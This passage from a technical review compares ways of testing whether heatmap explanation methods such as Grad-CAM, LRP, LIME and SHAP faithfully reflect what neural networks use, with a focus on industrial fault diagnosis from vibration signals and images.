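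The survey also describes the task as anomaly detection, because it treats deciding whether a fault is present as a two-class problem. Both of Mey and Neufeld's tasks were classification in the stricter sense, and the pair left anomaly detection as an open question. Global LIME would need changes to work for anomaly detection, because it fills the removed bands with data from the opposite class, and a detector trained only on normal recordings has no opposite class.

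## Other comparisons against planted or expert-labelled features

Mey and Neufeld knew how their two classes of signal differed, but not which differences their networks relied on. Other researchers have planted a feature in the data and made everything else useless for predicting the class, so that an accurate network has to use the planted feature. Studies of real faults usually lack this control and label features using what engineers know about the fault.

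### Making a network depend on one feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, started with photographs of bird species that a network easily confuses. For each pair of species, they kept a photograph's label with probability r and otherwise swapped it for the other label. A network that looks only at the bird then has limited accuracy:

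expected accuracy without the planted feature ≤ max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird in a photograph doesn't help predict its label. The team then altered every photograph in one of the two new classes, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that now classifies 95% of the photographs correctly must be using the alteration, because the chance of guessing that well on 200 test photographs is about 1 in 10⁴⁴.

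An earlier benchmark, which gave dogs and birds different backgrounds, lacked this safeguard. Its designers expected heatmaps to mark only the background, but a network that Zhou and colleagues trained on the same data could classify the pictures from the animal alone, the background alone, or both.

The team used five alterations: blurring the edges, darkening the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, randomising some pixels in a stripe, and adding a watermark. The label covers every area that an alteration could affect in either class, because a network can also use the absence of a feature. For example, if one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network could recognise the second class by its empty top edge. A label covering only the bottom would then make a correct heatmap look wrong.

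The score is the share of the heatmap's total absolute value that falls inside the label. If the network relies only on the altered area, a faithful heatmap should score nearly 100%, however small that area is. A random heatmap would score the share of the picture that the area covers.

The team trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% of which reached a test accuracy above 95%. They explained these networks with Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and two methods based on plain gradients, but not with LRP. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates how much an input changes the output, on average, when it is added to a random selection of the other inputs. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the label covered 40% of the picture, but no method came consistently close to 100%. The results for Grad-CAM and LIME appear only as plots.

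The heatmaps often marked a watermark better when its presence identified the class than when its absence did. Zhou and colleagues point out that LIME can easily hide a watermark by covering it, but can hardly create one that way. The same problem would arise if a network recognised a healthy motor by its missing harmonics, unless LIME filled the covered parts with data from faulty motors.

Two further tests used the same random labels. In the first, most methods' scores rose only slightly or fluctuated as a network's accuracy rose during training, even though the network must have been relying more on the planted feature. In the second, the team made the alterations fainter or stronger. Only SHAP's scores for watermarks followed a consistent trend, with higher scores for larger watermarks. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because people are most likely to need help with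 the faint ones.

The team then raised r in steps from 0.5 to 1, so that the bird became informative again. A network can divide its reliance between the bird and the alteration in many ways, so there is no single right heatmap. As a standard, the team used the Shapley value of each part's contribution to accuracy. For a near-perfect network this gives

share due to the altered area ≥ 1.5 − r

or at least 90% at r = 0.6 and 50% at r = 1. Many heatmaps violated the bound. The standard favours SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, but even SHAP followed the expected trend only for watermarks.

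The coarse grid of the last layer is a likely cause of Grad-CAM's errors here, as are features that depend on distant pixels. Averaging the gradients can't be the cause, because ResNet-34 is one of the networks for which Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same maps.

The label may also explain some of the shortfall. Zhou and colleagues assume that an accurate network relies only on the altered area. This is reasonable for a watermark but less so for a darkened centre, because a network can detect an unusually dark centre by comparing it with the surroundings. The surroundings would then be suppressor variables, and a faithful heatmap could mark them.

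The team recommends a "dry run" before anyone relies on an explanation method. This involves training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method marks that feature. An engineer could do this by randomly labelling recordings from a healthy motor, adding a weak tone to one class and training the plant's usual network on them. If a method misses the tone, the engineer has little reason to trust it to find an unknown shortcut in the same kind of spectrum.

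### Choosing the right object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the label is the set of pixels belonging to that sphere. The label changes with the question, so a method that marks everything conspicuous, rather than just the object asked about, will score badly.

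The network consists of a small CNN, a component that reads the question, and several fully connected layers. It correctly answered 98.2% of the 39,761 questions about single objects. Every question has at least two possible answers, so the network could have guessed on at most about 3.6% of them.

The team compared ten methods, including LRP and Grad-CAM. They concentrated on methods that always give the same heatmap for the same input, which rules out LIME. They scored each heatmap on two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's mass that falls inside the label. Rank accuracy is the share of the k highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the label, where k is the number of pixels in the label. The table gives the averages for correctly answered questions. Large objects have more than 1,000 visible pixels in a 128 × 128 picture.

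| Method | Mass, object in question | Rank, object in question | Mass, large objects only | Rank, large objects only | Mass, any object in the scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

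Grad-CAM put about two-thirds of its mass on the empty background. Its median rank accuracy was 0.01, so for half the questions it missed the object almost completely. The team left out cases where Grad-CAM's map was zero everywhere.

Arras and colleagues attribute the poor result to Grad-CAM's averaging, which makes sense. A channel that responds to spheres is active at every sphere in the scene. Only the gradients at each position show which sphere the question is about, and Grad-CAM averages them across positions. The averaging may matter less for a photograph of a part with a single scratch, but it could matter a lot for a spectrum in which one channel responds to every narrow peak and the later layers use only one of those peaks.

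LRP's high score depends on the choice of rules. The best version used the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every hidden layer and a special rule for the input layer. The epsilon rule in all layers did very poorly. LRP's success here is compatible with its failure on the vibration signals, because Mey and Neufeld used LRP-Z, which equals gradient times input on ReLU networks. Gradient times input had only about half of LRP's mass accuracy here, even though the team tried several variants of it.

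Arras and colleagues expect that gradient times input would have done better if they had shifted the pixel values to an average of zero, which would have brought the grey background close to zero.

The team tuned every method on the benchmark and reported its highest-scoring version. An engineer without labels can't do this and may end up with a much worse version. For example, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the actual one, had a mass accuracy of 0.71 with an average colour as the reference and 0.27 with black. Samek is one of the inventors of LRP, although every method had the same opportunity for tuning.

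The network probably used the labelled object, since the background is uninformative and the network was nearly always right. As a further check, the team looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. On these questions, LRP scored 0.87 for mass and 0.73 for rank, and Grad-CAM scored 0.09 and 0.16, almost the same as before. For questions about shape, the network might also use the object's shadow, which the label leaves out.

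The team also tested the methods on 100,000 questions that were more complex and can involve several objects, comparisons or counting. The right label is less clear for these questions. For "How many objects are left from the grey cube?", it could cover the cube alone or the cube and everything to its left. The team therefore made several labels for each question and excluded counting questions from the comparison. With the narrowest label, LRP scored 0.82 for mass and 0.64 for rank, while Grad-CAM scored 0.15 and 0.22. The order of the methods was largely the same whichever label the team used.

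### Simulated bearing and gear faults

When a ball in a bearing rolls over a crack, the short knock makes the machine ring at one of its resonances. In *CS-SHAP*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated such signals, with two series of knocks in each recording and about as much noise as signal.

| Series of knocks | Frequency of the ringing | Knocks per second | Classes that contain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
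| Shared | 1.5 kHz | 50 | All three |
| Healthy | Random, 1 to 4 kHz | Random, 20 to 200 | Healthy |
| Fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 | Fault 1 |
| Fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 | Fault 2 |

A CNN trained on the raw signals classified 99.98% of the test recordings correctly. The team then compared Grad-CAM with five versions of SHAP, but did not test LRP or LIME. One version of SHAP scores moments in time, one scores frequencies, and three use more elaborate representations. The team's own version, CS-SHAP, produces a map with the frequency of the ringing on one axis and the rate of the knocks on the other. The team converts the recording into this form and places the reverse conversion in front of the network, so the network needs no retraining.

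The team judged the heatmaps by eye and preferred their own method. Grad-CAM's map, which showed moments in time, was coarse and uninformative, but SHAP's map over time was uninformative too. The comparison therefore reflects the choice of axes more than the quality of Grad-CAM.

CS-SHAP gave the shared knocks a score of zero, but this is weak evidence that it can ignore a decoy. SHAP measures a component's importance by replacing it with the same component from other recordings. The shared knocks occur in every recording at nearly the same strength, so replacing them changes little, and SHAP would give them a low score with almost any network. Mey and Neufeld's test of Global LIME has the same weakness.

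For a healthy recording, CS-SHAP marked the absence of both faults as evidence of health, which LRP-Z can't do. It is less certain that the network used both properties of each fault, because either the 2.5 kHz ringing or the rate of 100 knocks per second would be enough to identify fault 1. A simulated signal with the ringing of fault 1 and the knocking rate of fault 2 would help show which property the network relies on.

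The team also used recordings of real bearings (only 119 per class) and gears (only 76 per class). These had no planted features, so the team identified the characteristic components by inspecting a recording from each class. The labels therefore probably favour strong components, which are easy to match. Two of the bearing faults caused ringing near 3.3 kHz. SHAP over frequency gave this region both positive and negative scores for the same fault, while CS-SHAP separated the two faults by their knocking rates.

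### A faster approximation of SHAP

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, reused the simulated signals to test a faster version of SHAP. Let v(S) be the network's average output when the inputs in the set S keep their own values and all others take values from other recordings. With d inputs in total and s of them in S, SHAP's score for input i is

ψ_i = Σ_S [s!(d − s − 1)!/d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

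The sum covers every set S that leaves out i, so the number of terms doubles with each extra input. SHEP keeps only the two extreme cases, removing i from the complete recording and adding i to an otherwise replaced one:

SHEP_i = ½ [v(all) − v(all without i)] + ½ [v(i alone) − v(none)]

With two inputs, the SHEP and SHAP formulas are identical. If a network outputs 1 when at least one of two harmonics is present, and the other recordings contain neither, then removing one harmonic changes nothing and adding one to an empty recording raises the output by 1. Each harmonic gets the average, 0.5, which avoids the error that LIME makes with a narrow kernel. With three interchangeable harmonics, SHAP gives each one-third, but SHEP still gives each 0.5, so SHEP's scores add up to 1.5 when the output is 1.

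The researchers compared SHEP with two simpler methods, Mask and Scale, which test one part of the signal at a time. SHEP's heatmaps were more similar to SHAP's, mainly because Mask and Scale overlook evidence from missing components. But the score measures only similarity to SHAP and does not use the planted knocks. It shows that SHEP is a good substitute for SHAP, which is useful when speed matters. It does not show that either method is faithful. As in *CS-SHAP*, the researchers were testing their own method.

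### The frequency an engineer would look for

In a real bearing, the bearing's geometry and the shaft speed determine how often the balls hit a crack in the outer ring. Engineers call this rate the ball pass frequency of the outer ring, or BPFO. They look for it in the envelope spectrum, which shows how often bursts of vibration repeat rather than how fast the machine rings during each burst.

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, wanted to know whether networks trained on raw vibration signals use the same evidence. A heatmap over thousands of moments in time can't easily answer that. They therefore split the signal x into its envelope a and its phase r, so that

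x = a · cos(r)

They calculated the spectrum X of the envelope and put the reverse calculation in front of the trained network f:

f_env(X) = f( F⁻¹(X) · cos(r) )

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform. The phase stays fixed, and the original network produces the same output as before. An explanation method applied to f_env now gives a score φ_i to each frequency i in the envelope spectrum.

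Let I be the set of frequencies that an engineer would check, which are the BPFO and its ten harmonics. Real bearings can deviate from the theoretical values by up to 2%, so the team included everything within that margin. They measured alignment with an informative attribution share (IAS) and an informative signal-to-noise ratio (ISNR):

IAS = Σ_(i in I) |φ_i| / Σ_i |φ_i|

ISNR = 10 log₁₀( Σ_(i in I) φ_i² / Σ_(i not in I) φ_i² )

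IAS is the share of the heatmap's mass inside the label. It can look low if the label is small and many other frequencies have small scores. At 1,500 RPM, the bearings in this study have a BPFO of 76.32 Hz (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*). At that speed, the label covers about 200 Hz of a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz, so a uniform heatmap would have an IAS of about 0.6%.

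ISNR squares the scores, which gives more weight to strong peaks. Suppose a heatmap has a score of 0.5 at the BPFO and 0.001 at each of 500 other frequencies. Its IAS is 50%, but its ISNR is 27 decibels, because the squared score inside the label is 500 times the sum of the squared scores outside it.

### Which network thinks like an engineer?

Decker and colleagues used recordings from Paderborn University of six healthy bearings, six with artificial damage to the outer ring and five that had developed real damage in accelerated wear tests. They trained a CNN, a fully connected network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the signal in sequence, to distinguish healthy bearings from those with artificial damage. They tested the networks on real damage at the original 1,500 RPM and at 900 RPM. They compared the networks with a simple rule that reports a fault whenever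 the BPFO and its harmonics contain enough of the energy in the envelope spectrum.

Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that the detector reports.

| Detector | Artificial damage, precision / recall | Real damage, precision / recall | Real damage at 900 RPM, precision / recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN | 0.992 / 0.999 | 0.988 / 0.956 | 0.994 / 0.581 |
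| LSTM | 0.995 / 0.993 | 0.991 / 0.814 | 0.996 / 0.524 |
| Fully connected | 0.980 / 0.996 | 0.958 / 0.639 | 0.487 / 0.462 |
| Simple rule | 0.949 / 0.815 | 0.701 / 0.751 | 0.657 / 0.844 |

The three networks performed almost equally well on artificial damage, so these results would not help an engineer choose between them. Their alignment scores differed more. For faults that the simple rule could detect, the CNN was most closely aligned with the engineer's frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. Recall on real damage followed the same order. At 900 RPM, the CNN and the LSTM were again more closely aligned than the fully connected network and had much higher precision.

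Decker and colleagues used labelled features differently from Mey and Neufeld. They compared explanations with the features to judge the networks, not to rank the explanation methods. They calculated the alignment with LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and GradSHAP, a gradient-based version of SHAP, so that their conclusions would not depend on a single method. If a network's heatmap missed the BPFO, they treated this as evidence about the network, assuming that the heatmap was faithful enough to support that inference. Their results don't show whether LIME was better or worse than the other methods.

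Their use of LIME and integrated gradients shows that both can work with a converted signal, in this case the envelope spectrum. *SHEP* excluded LIME and gradient-based methods from its comparison on the grounds that they are unsuitable for converted or grouped inputs, which may be true of some other representations.

The link between alignment and performance is promising but rests on little evidence. With three networks, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six. The 4,059 recordings of real damage come from only five damaged bearings. A larger test would be to train many networks that are equally accurate on artificial damage and check whether alignment predicts their accuracy on bearings from other machines.

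Low alignment doesn't always indicate a flaw in the network. All three networks had much lower alignment on faults that the simple rule missed. Decker and colleagues conclude that the networks detect these faults by other signs, which is desirable in a network meant to find more faults than the rule does.

### Training a network to match the labels

Some manufacturers also have labels for images, in the form of masks that outline each defect. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) used these masks to train fault classifiers, not only to evaluate them. Their photographs of bottles came from MVTec-AD, a widely used collection of industrial images, and included 63 bottles with breaks or contamination.

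For a defective bottle with a mask, training minimises

classification error + λ · [ MSE(A, M) + 0.5 · (1 − cos(A, M)) ]

where M is the mask, A is the average of all channels in the last convolutional layer, MSE is the mean squared difference between them, and cos is their cosine similarity. The weight λ rises to 0.5 during training. The extra term rewards the network for being active where the defect is.

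The researchers tested how well the maps agreed with the masks on defective bottles kept out of training, using pixel-level AUROC, which measures how well a map separates defective pixels from the rest. AUROC rose by 18.0% for the EfficientNetB0 network and 18.7% for ResNet50 when the training data also included synthetic defects. Four of eight comparisons were statistically significant before correction for multiple tests. Classification accuracy did not change significantly. Each training run had only about 9 to 12 real defective bottles for this test, but the researchers repeated the process five times.

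A company could thus make its maps agree better with the masks without changing the explanation method or noticeably improving the detector. The agreement is also weak evidence of what determines the output, because the map A is only an average of activity and contains no information about the layers that follow. A network could learn to be active at the crack without that activity affecting the predicted class. Removing the crack from the photograph and measuring the change in the output would test more directly whether the output depends on the crack.

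### Asking the network for the fault frequency

Chen, Liu and colleagues use a network that outputs a fault class and an estimate of the fault frequency instead of a heatmap. An engineer can compare the estimate with the theoretical frequency for that class. On the Paderborn bearings, the estimate was off by 1.26 Hz on average for outer-ring faults and by 12.35 Hz for inner-ring faults.

Comparing the estimate with the theoretical value helps catch mistakes. When the two were within 5 Hz of each other, 0.03% of the fault classifications were wrong, compared with 15.31% when they differed by more than 20 Hz. The network's confidence score detected errors slightly better overall, with an AUROC of 0.983 against 0.970, but the frequency check caught a few errors that the network had made with more than 99% confidence.

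A matching frequency doesn't show that the network measured it. Each input lasts 16 milliseconds, during which the balls hit an outer-ring crack only about 1.2 times, too few to determine how often the hits repeat. All the Paderborn recordings in this study have the same shaft speed, so each class has one theoretical frequency. A network that recognised the class in some other way could output that frequency without measuring it. On a second data set with three speeds, the network's average error was 6.10 Hz, compared with 9.37 Hz for the best fixed frequency per class. It therefore used some information about speed, but Chen, Liu and colleagues think it probably relied on the shape of the signal.

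The check also fails when both outputs are wrong in the same way. The network classified 182 faulty recordings as healthy, and for many of these its frequency estimate also matched a healthy bearing.

### The comparisons side by side

None of these comparisons covers all three of Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME. The last column records whether evidence other than the heatmaps shows that the network used the labelled feature.

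| Study | Source of the labels | Methods compared | Winner | Use of the feature established independently? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | Alterations planted in photographs | Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods | SHAP, but far from perfect | Yes, through random labels and high accuracy |
| Arras and colleagues | The object that the question is about | LRP, Grad-CAM and eight others | LRP, after tuning on the benchmark | Largely, through the design and high accuracy |
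| *CS-SHAP* | Simulated knocks | Grad-CAM and five versions of SHAP | The team's own method, by eye | Partly, since either of two cues could be enough |
| *SHEP* | Simulated knocks, but scores based on similarity to SHAP | SHEP, Mask and Scale | The team's own method | Partly, for the same reason |
| Decker and colleagues | Theoretical fault frequency | LIME and three others, to compare networks | No ranking of methods | No |
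| Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues | Outlines of defects | Activity maps and Grad-CAM, to compare ways of training | No ranking of methods | No |
| Chen, Liu and colleagues | Theoretical fault frequency | No heatmaps | None | No |

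## Tests that alter the input or the network instead of using labels

An engineer who can't plant a feature in the data can still test a heatmap by removing the parts of the input it highlights and recording how the network's output changes. This perturbation test needs no labels. It also works when the network's prediction is wrong, because the tester tracks the probability of whichever class the network predicted.

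### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test treats the heatmap as a ranking. The tester removes the highest-ranked parts of the input, runs the network, removes the next ones, and continues until nothing is left. If the heatmap ranks the parts that the network needs first, the probability of the predicted class falls early, and the area under the curve is small:

Deletion area = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top-ranked share s) ds

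An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores the parts in the same order, so a large area is better.

Suppose a network gives a 95% probability that a motor is faulty. A tester removes the five bands of the motor's spectrum one at a time in the order given by one heatmap, then repeats the test with a second heatmap.

| Share removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
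| Probability of "faulty", map A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability of "faulty", map B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

Each step is 0.2 wide, so the area for map A is 0.2 × (0.95/2 + 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05/2) = 0.25. Map A is better, but the area is hard to interpret without a baseline. Nielsen and colleagues therefore also remove pixels in random order, and count a heatmap as good only if accuracy falls clearly faster than it does with random removal.

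Deletion and insertion tests can each miss a bad ranking that the other detects. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two harmonics is present, and a heatmap of five bands ranks one harmonic first and the other last. The insertion area is 0.9, the same as for a heatmap that ranks both harmonics at the top. The deletion area is 0.9 instead of 0.3, because the output doesn't fall until the last band is deleted. If the network outputs 1 only when both harmonics are present, only the insertion area differs between the two heatmaps.

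Both tests ignore the size of the scores. Faithfulness correlation, one of ten measures that Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, bring into one notation, does use it. The tester removes many different groups of parts, G, and calculates the correlation between

Σ_(i in G) h_i and f(x) − f(x without G)

where h_i is the heatmap's score for part i and f is the network's output. The correlation is high if groups with large total scores cause large changes.

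### What to put in place of the missing part

A network needs a value in every position, so "removing" a part means replacing it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings of explanation methods by deletion and insertion depend heavily on the replacement value. The three-band network from earlier, with score = 2 × harmonic + 0.1 × resonance, shows this. The faulty motor has a harmonic of 0.4 and a resonance of 10, while healthy motors have a harmonic of 0 and the same resonance.

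| Order of removal | Deletion area, replacing with zeros | Deletion area, replacing with healthy values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resonance, harmonic, fundamental | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Harmonic, resonance, fundamental | 0.63 | 1.13 |

Replacing inputs with zeros favours the order that LRP-Z would give, while replacing them with healthy values favours the order an engineer looking for the fault would want. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the replacement value among the hidden choices that can make an explanation misleading.

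As with LIME, replacing a band can produce a spectrum unlike anything in the training data. If the output then changes, the band may have been important, or the network may be reacting to a strange input. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by retraining the network and by choosing less disruptive replacements.

RemOve-And-Retrain (ROAR) alters the input. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), the tester ranks the features of every training example, removes a set percentage of them, and trains a new network on what remains. The new network then classifies test data altered in the same way. Because it was trained on data with similar gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed features carried information.

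Retraining takes a lot of computation, since comparing five methods at five percentages requires 25 new networks. It also changes what the test measures. If either of two harmonics identifies a fault and the original network used only one, a faithful heatmap would mark that one. The retrained network could switch to the other and lose no accuracy, so the heatmap would fail the test. The gaps can also reveal the class. If a method always marks low frequencies on faulty motors and high ones on healthy motors, the retrained network could classify the recordings by where the gap is.

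Less disruptive replacements avoid the need for retraining. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replace patches of a photograph with the same patches from a blurred copy, which removes texture but keeps the colours. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes another test meant to avoid retraining. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) keeps the retraining but corrects for a geometric problem with removing individual pixels, so the result doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. That could matter for vibration data, because engineers can describe the same recording over time or by frequency.

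### An audit of wafer inspection

In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied these tests to networks that sort semiconductor wafer maps into nine classes, such as a scratch, a ring of failures around the edge, or no defect pattern. A wafer map is a small picture of a silicon disc in which each pixel is background, a working chip or a failed chip.

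The team compared two CNNs, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, with two transformers, a vision transformer (ViT) and Swin. ViT cuts the picture into patches, and learned attention weights control how much information passes between them. Attention rollout multiplies these weights across the layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the decision. Swin keeps a feature map laid out like the picture, so the team could apply Grad-CAM to it as well as to the CNNs.

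The deletion area, averaged over three training runs with zeros as the replacement value, was 0.211 for the ViT with attention rollout, 0.432 for Swin, 0.495 for ResNet18 and 0.525 for DenseNet121. The ViT was the least accurate classifier, but the gap remained when the team kept only wafers that all four networks classified correctly.

These figures compare pairs of networks and methods, so they can't show whether the ViT or attention rollout deserves the credit. The team therefore also explained every network with RISE, which hides random parts of the picture 4,000 times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network stayed confident:

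S = (1/N) Σ_i f_c(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i

Here M_i is a mask, x ⊙ M_i is the picture with that mask applied, and f_c is the probability of the class. The table gives deletion areas for one training run per network on 198 wafers.

| Network and method | Method's own order, zeros | Random order, zeros | RISE, zeros | Method's own order, blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
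| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

On the two CNNs, Grad-CAM was no better than random at choosing which pixels to remove. For ResNet18, it highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left corner of every wafer. RISE did far better on the same networks, so the networks did depend on particular pixels that Grad-CAM missed. However, RISE had an advantage because it hides parts of the picture by setting them to zero, which is also how the test removes pixels.

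Coarse maps probably explain part of Grad-CAM's failure. For a 64 × 64 pixel picture, Swin's last feature map has only 2 × 2 positions, as do those of standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121. Four values are too few to rank 4,096 pixels usefully. The team used only the last stage of each network, so Grad-CAM might do better on an earlier layer.

Jia and colleagues argue that a method works best when it uses the operations by which the network passes information to the classifier. As evidence, they applied Grad-CAM to the ViT, where its deletion area rose to 0.492, about the same as random order. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because Grad-CAM may have produced blank maps, which would fail the test whether or not the theory is right. The ViT's classifier uses a separate summary token instead of the patches, so the patches in the last layer may have no gradient at all, and the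 one example the team shows is blank.

Blurring moved the two CNNs ahead of the two transformers. The abstract calls this a reversal, but the order within each pair stayed the same, and three of the four areas lie within 0.02 of each other. The team suggests that the network can still recognise a compact cluster of failed chips after blurring, which penalises a heatmap that marks the cluster precisely. Zero is a natural replacement value for wafers because it is the background value, although a wafer with holes in the middle is also unlike the training data. The team reports no result for a random order in the blurred test, so it is unclear whether 0.559 is a good score.

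### The same audit on pictures of defects

The team repeated the audit on MVTec AD, the source of the bottle photographs in Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues' study. The team pooled all 15 product types, fine-tuned pretrained networks to separate good items from defective ones, and tested the heatmaps on 200 defective items. Because the dataset includes defect outlines, the team could also calculate the overlap (IoU).

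| Network and method | Deletion area, own method | Deletion area, RISE | IoU, own method | IoU, RISE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

On all four wafer networks, the method that agreed better with the defect outlines scored as less faithful in the deletion test. Grad-CAM now beat RISE on the three networks where the team used Grad-CAM, and attention rollout had the worst deletion area of the networks' own methods.

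I would be careful about treating the deletion scores here as the truth, though. For DenseNet121 with RISE, the deletion area was 0.938 and the insertion area 0.937. Areas that high mean the network classified the picture as defective even when almost all of it was missing. The network probably treats nearly any damaged picture as a defective product, so the order of removal hardly matters. This would make the problem of strange inputs especially serious, because a blanked-out patch may itself look like a fault.

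The overlap scores are also limited because the team counted the highest-ranked half of each heatmap's pixels as marked. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have an IoU of only 0.10 for a defect that covers 5% of the picture. The study trained each network only once. Jia and colleagues present it as exploratory and conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of network, method and replacement value.

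### Predicting the life of aircraft engines

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, LRP, Grad-CAM and saliency maps (here, the plain gradient) on their aircraft-engine network. On 256 simulated recordings, they calculated seven measures from earlier work and one of their own, called acumen. They ran LIME and SHAP with five replacement values each, which gave 13 sets of results in total.

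They conclude that Grad-CAM was the best method, with the highest value on five of the eight measures and nearly the highest on two more, but the results in their table are less clear-cut.

| Measure | What it checks | Property | Highest value | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The same input gets the same heatmap | Consistency | 1.000, a tie of seven | 1.000 |
| Separability | Different inputs get different heatmaps | Consistency | 1.000, a tie of twelve | 1.000 |
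| Stability | Similar inputs get similar heatmaps | Consistency | 0.653, Grad-CAM | 0.653 |
| Selectivity | The error grows as marked parts are set to zero | Faithfulness | 0.835, LIME with zeros | 0.741 |
| Coherence | How much the error changes after a removal guided by the heatmap | Faithfulness | 0.196, Grad-CAM | 0.196 |
| Completeness | The error after that removal divided by the error before | Faithfulness | 1.017, LIME with zeros | 0.947 |
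| Congruency | How much coherence varies between inputs | Consistency | 0.171, Grad-CAM | 0.171 |
| Acumen | Marked parts drop in the ranking once altered | Response to the input | 0.761, SHAP with zeros | 0.435 |

Two of the five wins are ties with most of the other methods. Grad-CAM's completeness score is close to the maximum according to the text, but it is the lowest of all the methods, although the range is narrow. Grad-CAM also came last on acumen according to the text, but LIME and SHAP did worse when they replaced segments with values of one.

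Identity, separability and stability don't measure faithfulness, because a heatmap that copied the input would score perfectly on all three without using the network. They can still expose a practical problem, since LIME with random noise almost never gave the same heatmap twice. Oddly, LIME also failed with each segment's mean but passed with zeros, although the mean is no more random than zero.

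Coherence and congruency are hard to interpret. The paper defines coherence as the change in error after removing the *unimportant* parts. The change should then be small for a good heatmap, and Grad-CAM's value would be the worst instead of the best. Elsewhere, the paper describes some of its measures as altering the most important parts, in which case a large change would be good. Congruency is the standard deviation of coherence, and it isn't obvious why more variation would be better.

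Selectivity is the clearest test of faithfulness because it adapts the deletion test to a network that outputs a number. LIME scored highest, at 0.835, when it replaced parts of the input with zeros. SHAP with zeros scored 0.800 and Grad-CAM 0.741, while LRP scored 0.599 and the saliency maps 0.450. But the test also replaced parts with zeros, and when LIME used means instead, its score fell to 0.573. Part of LIME's lead may therefore come from using the same replacement value as the test, as RISE did on the wafers.

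Selectivity also tracks the prediction error instead of the output, so it can miss a large effect from removing a part. If an engine has 50 flights left and the removal moves the network's output from 60 to 40, the error is 10 both before and after.

Grad-CAM had its own advantage. The team added terms to the formula that average the gradients separately over time and over the sensors, searched for the best weights in steps of 0.1, and tried every convolutional layer. The best version used the second layer, and selectivity and stability got worse in deeper layers. Standard Grad-CAM, which uses the last layer, would probably score lower.

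### Replacing the weights with random numbers

In the main experiment of *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the network instead of the input. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and made a new heatmap at each stage. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same can't have depended on that learning.

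They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training examples, and compared their heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop and its combination with Grad-CAM failed the first. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical when the early layers changed, but they confirmed that the maps do not depend on the last layers.

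Grad-CAM passed more clearly on some similarity measures than on others. One of the measures, SSIM, compares two pictures patch by patch. On the Inception network, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar by SSIM as Guided Backprop's did, possibly because smooth, coarse maps tend to resemble each other.

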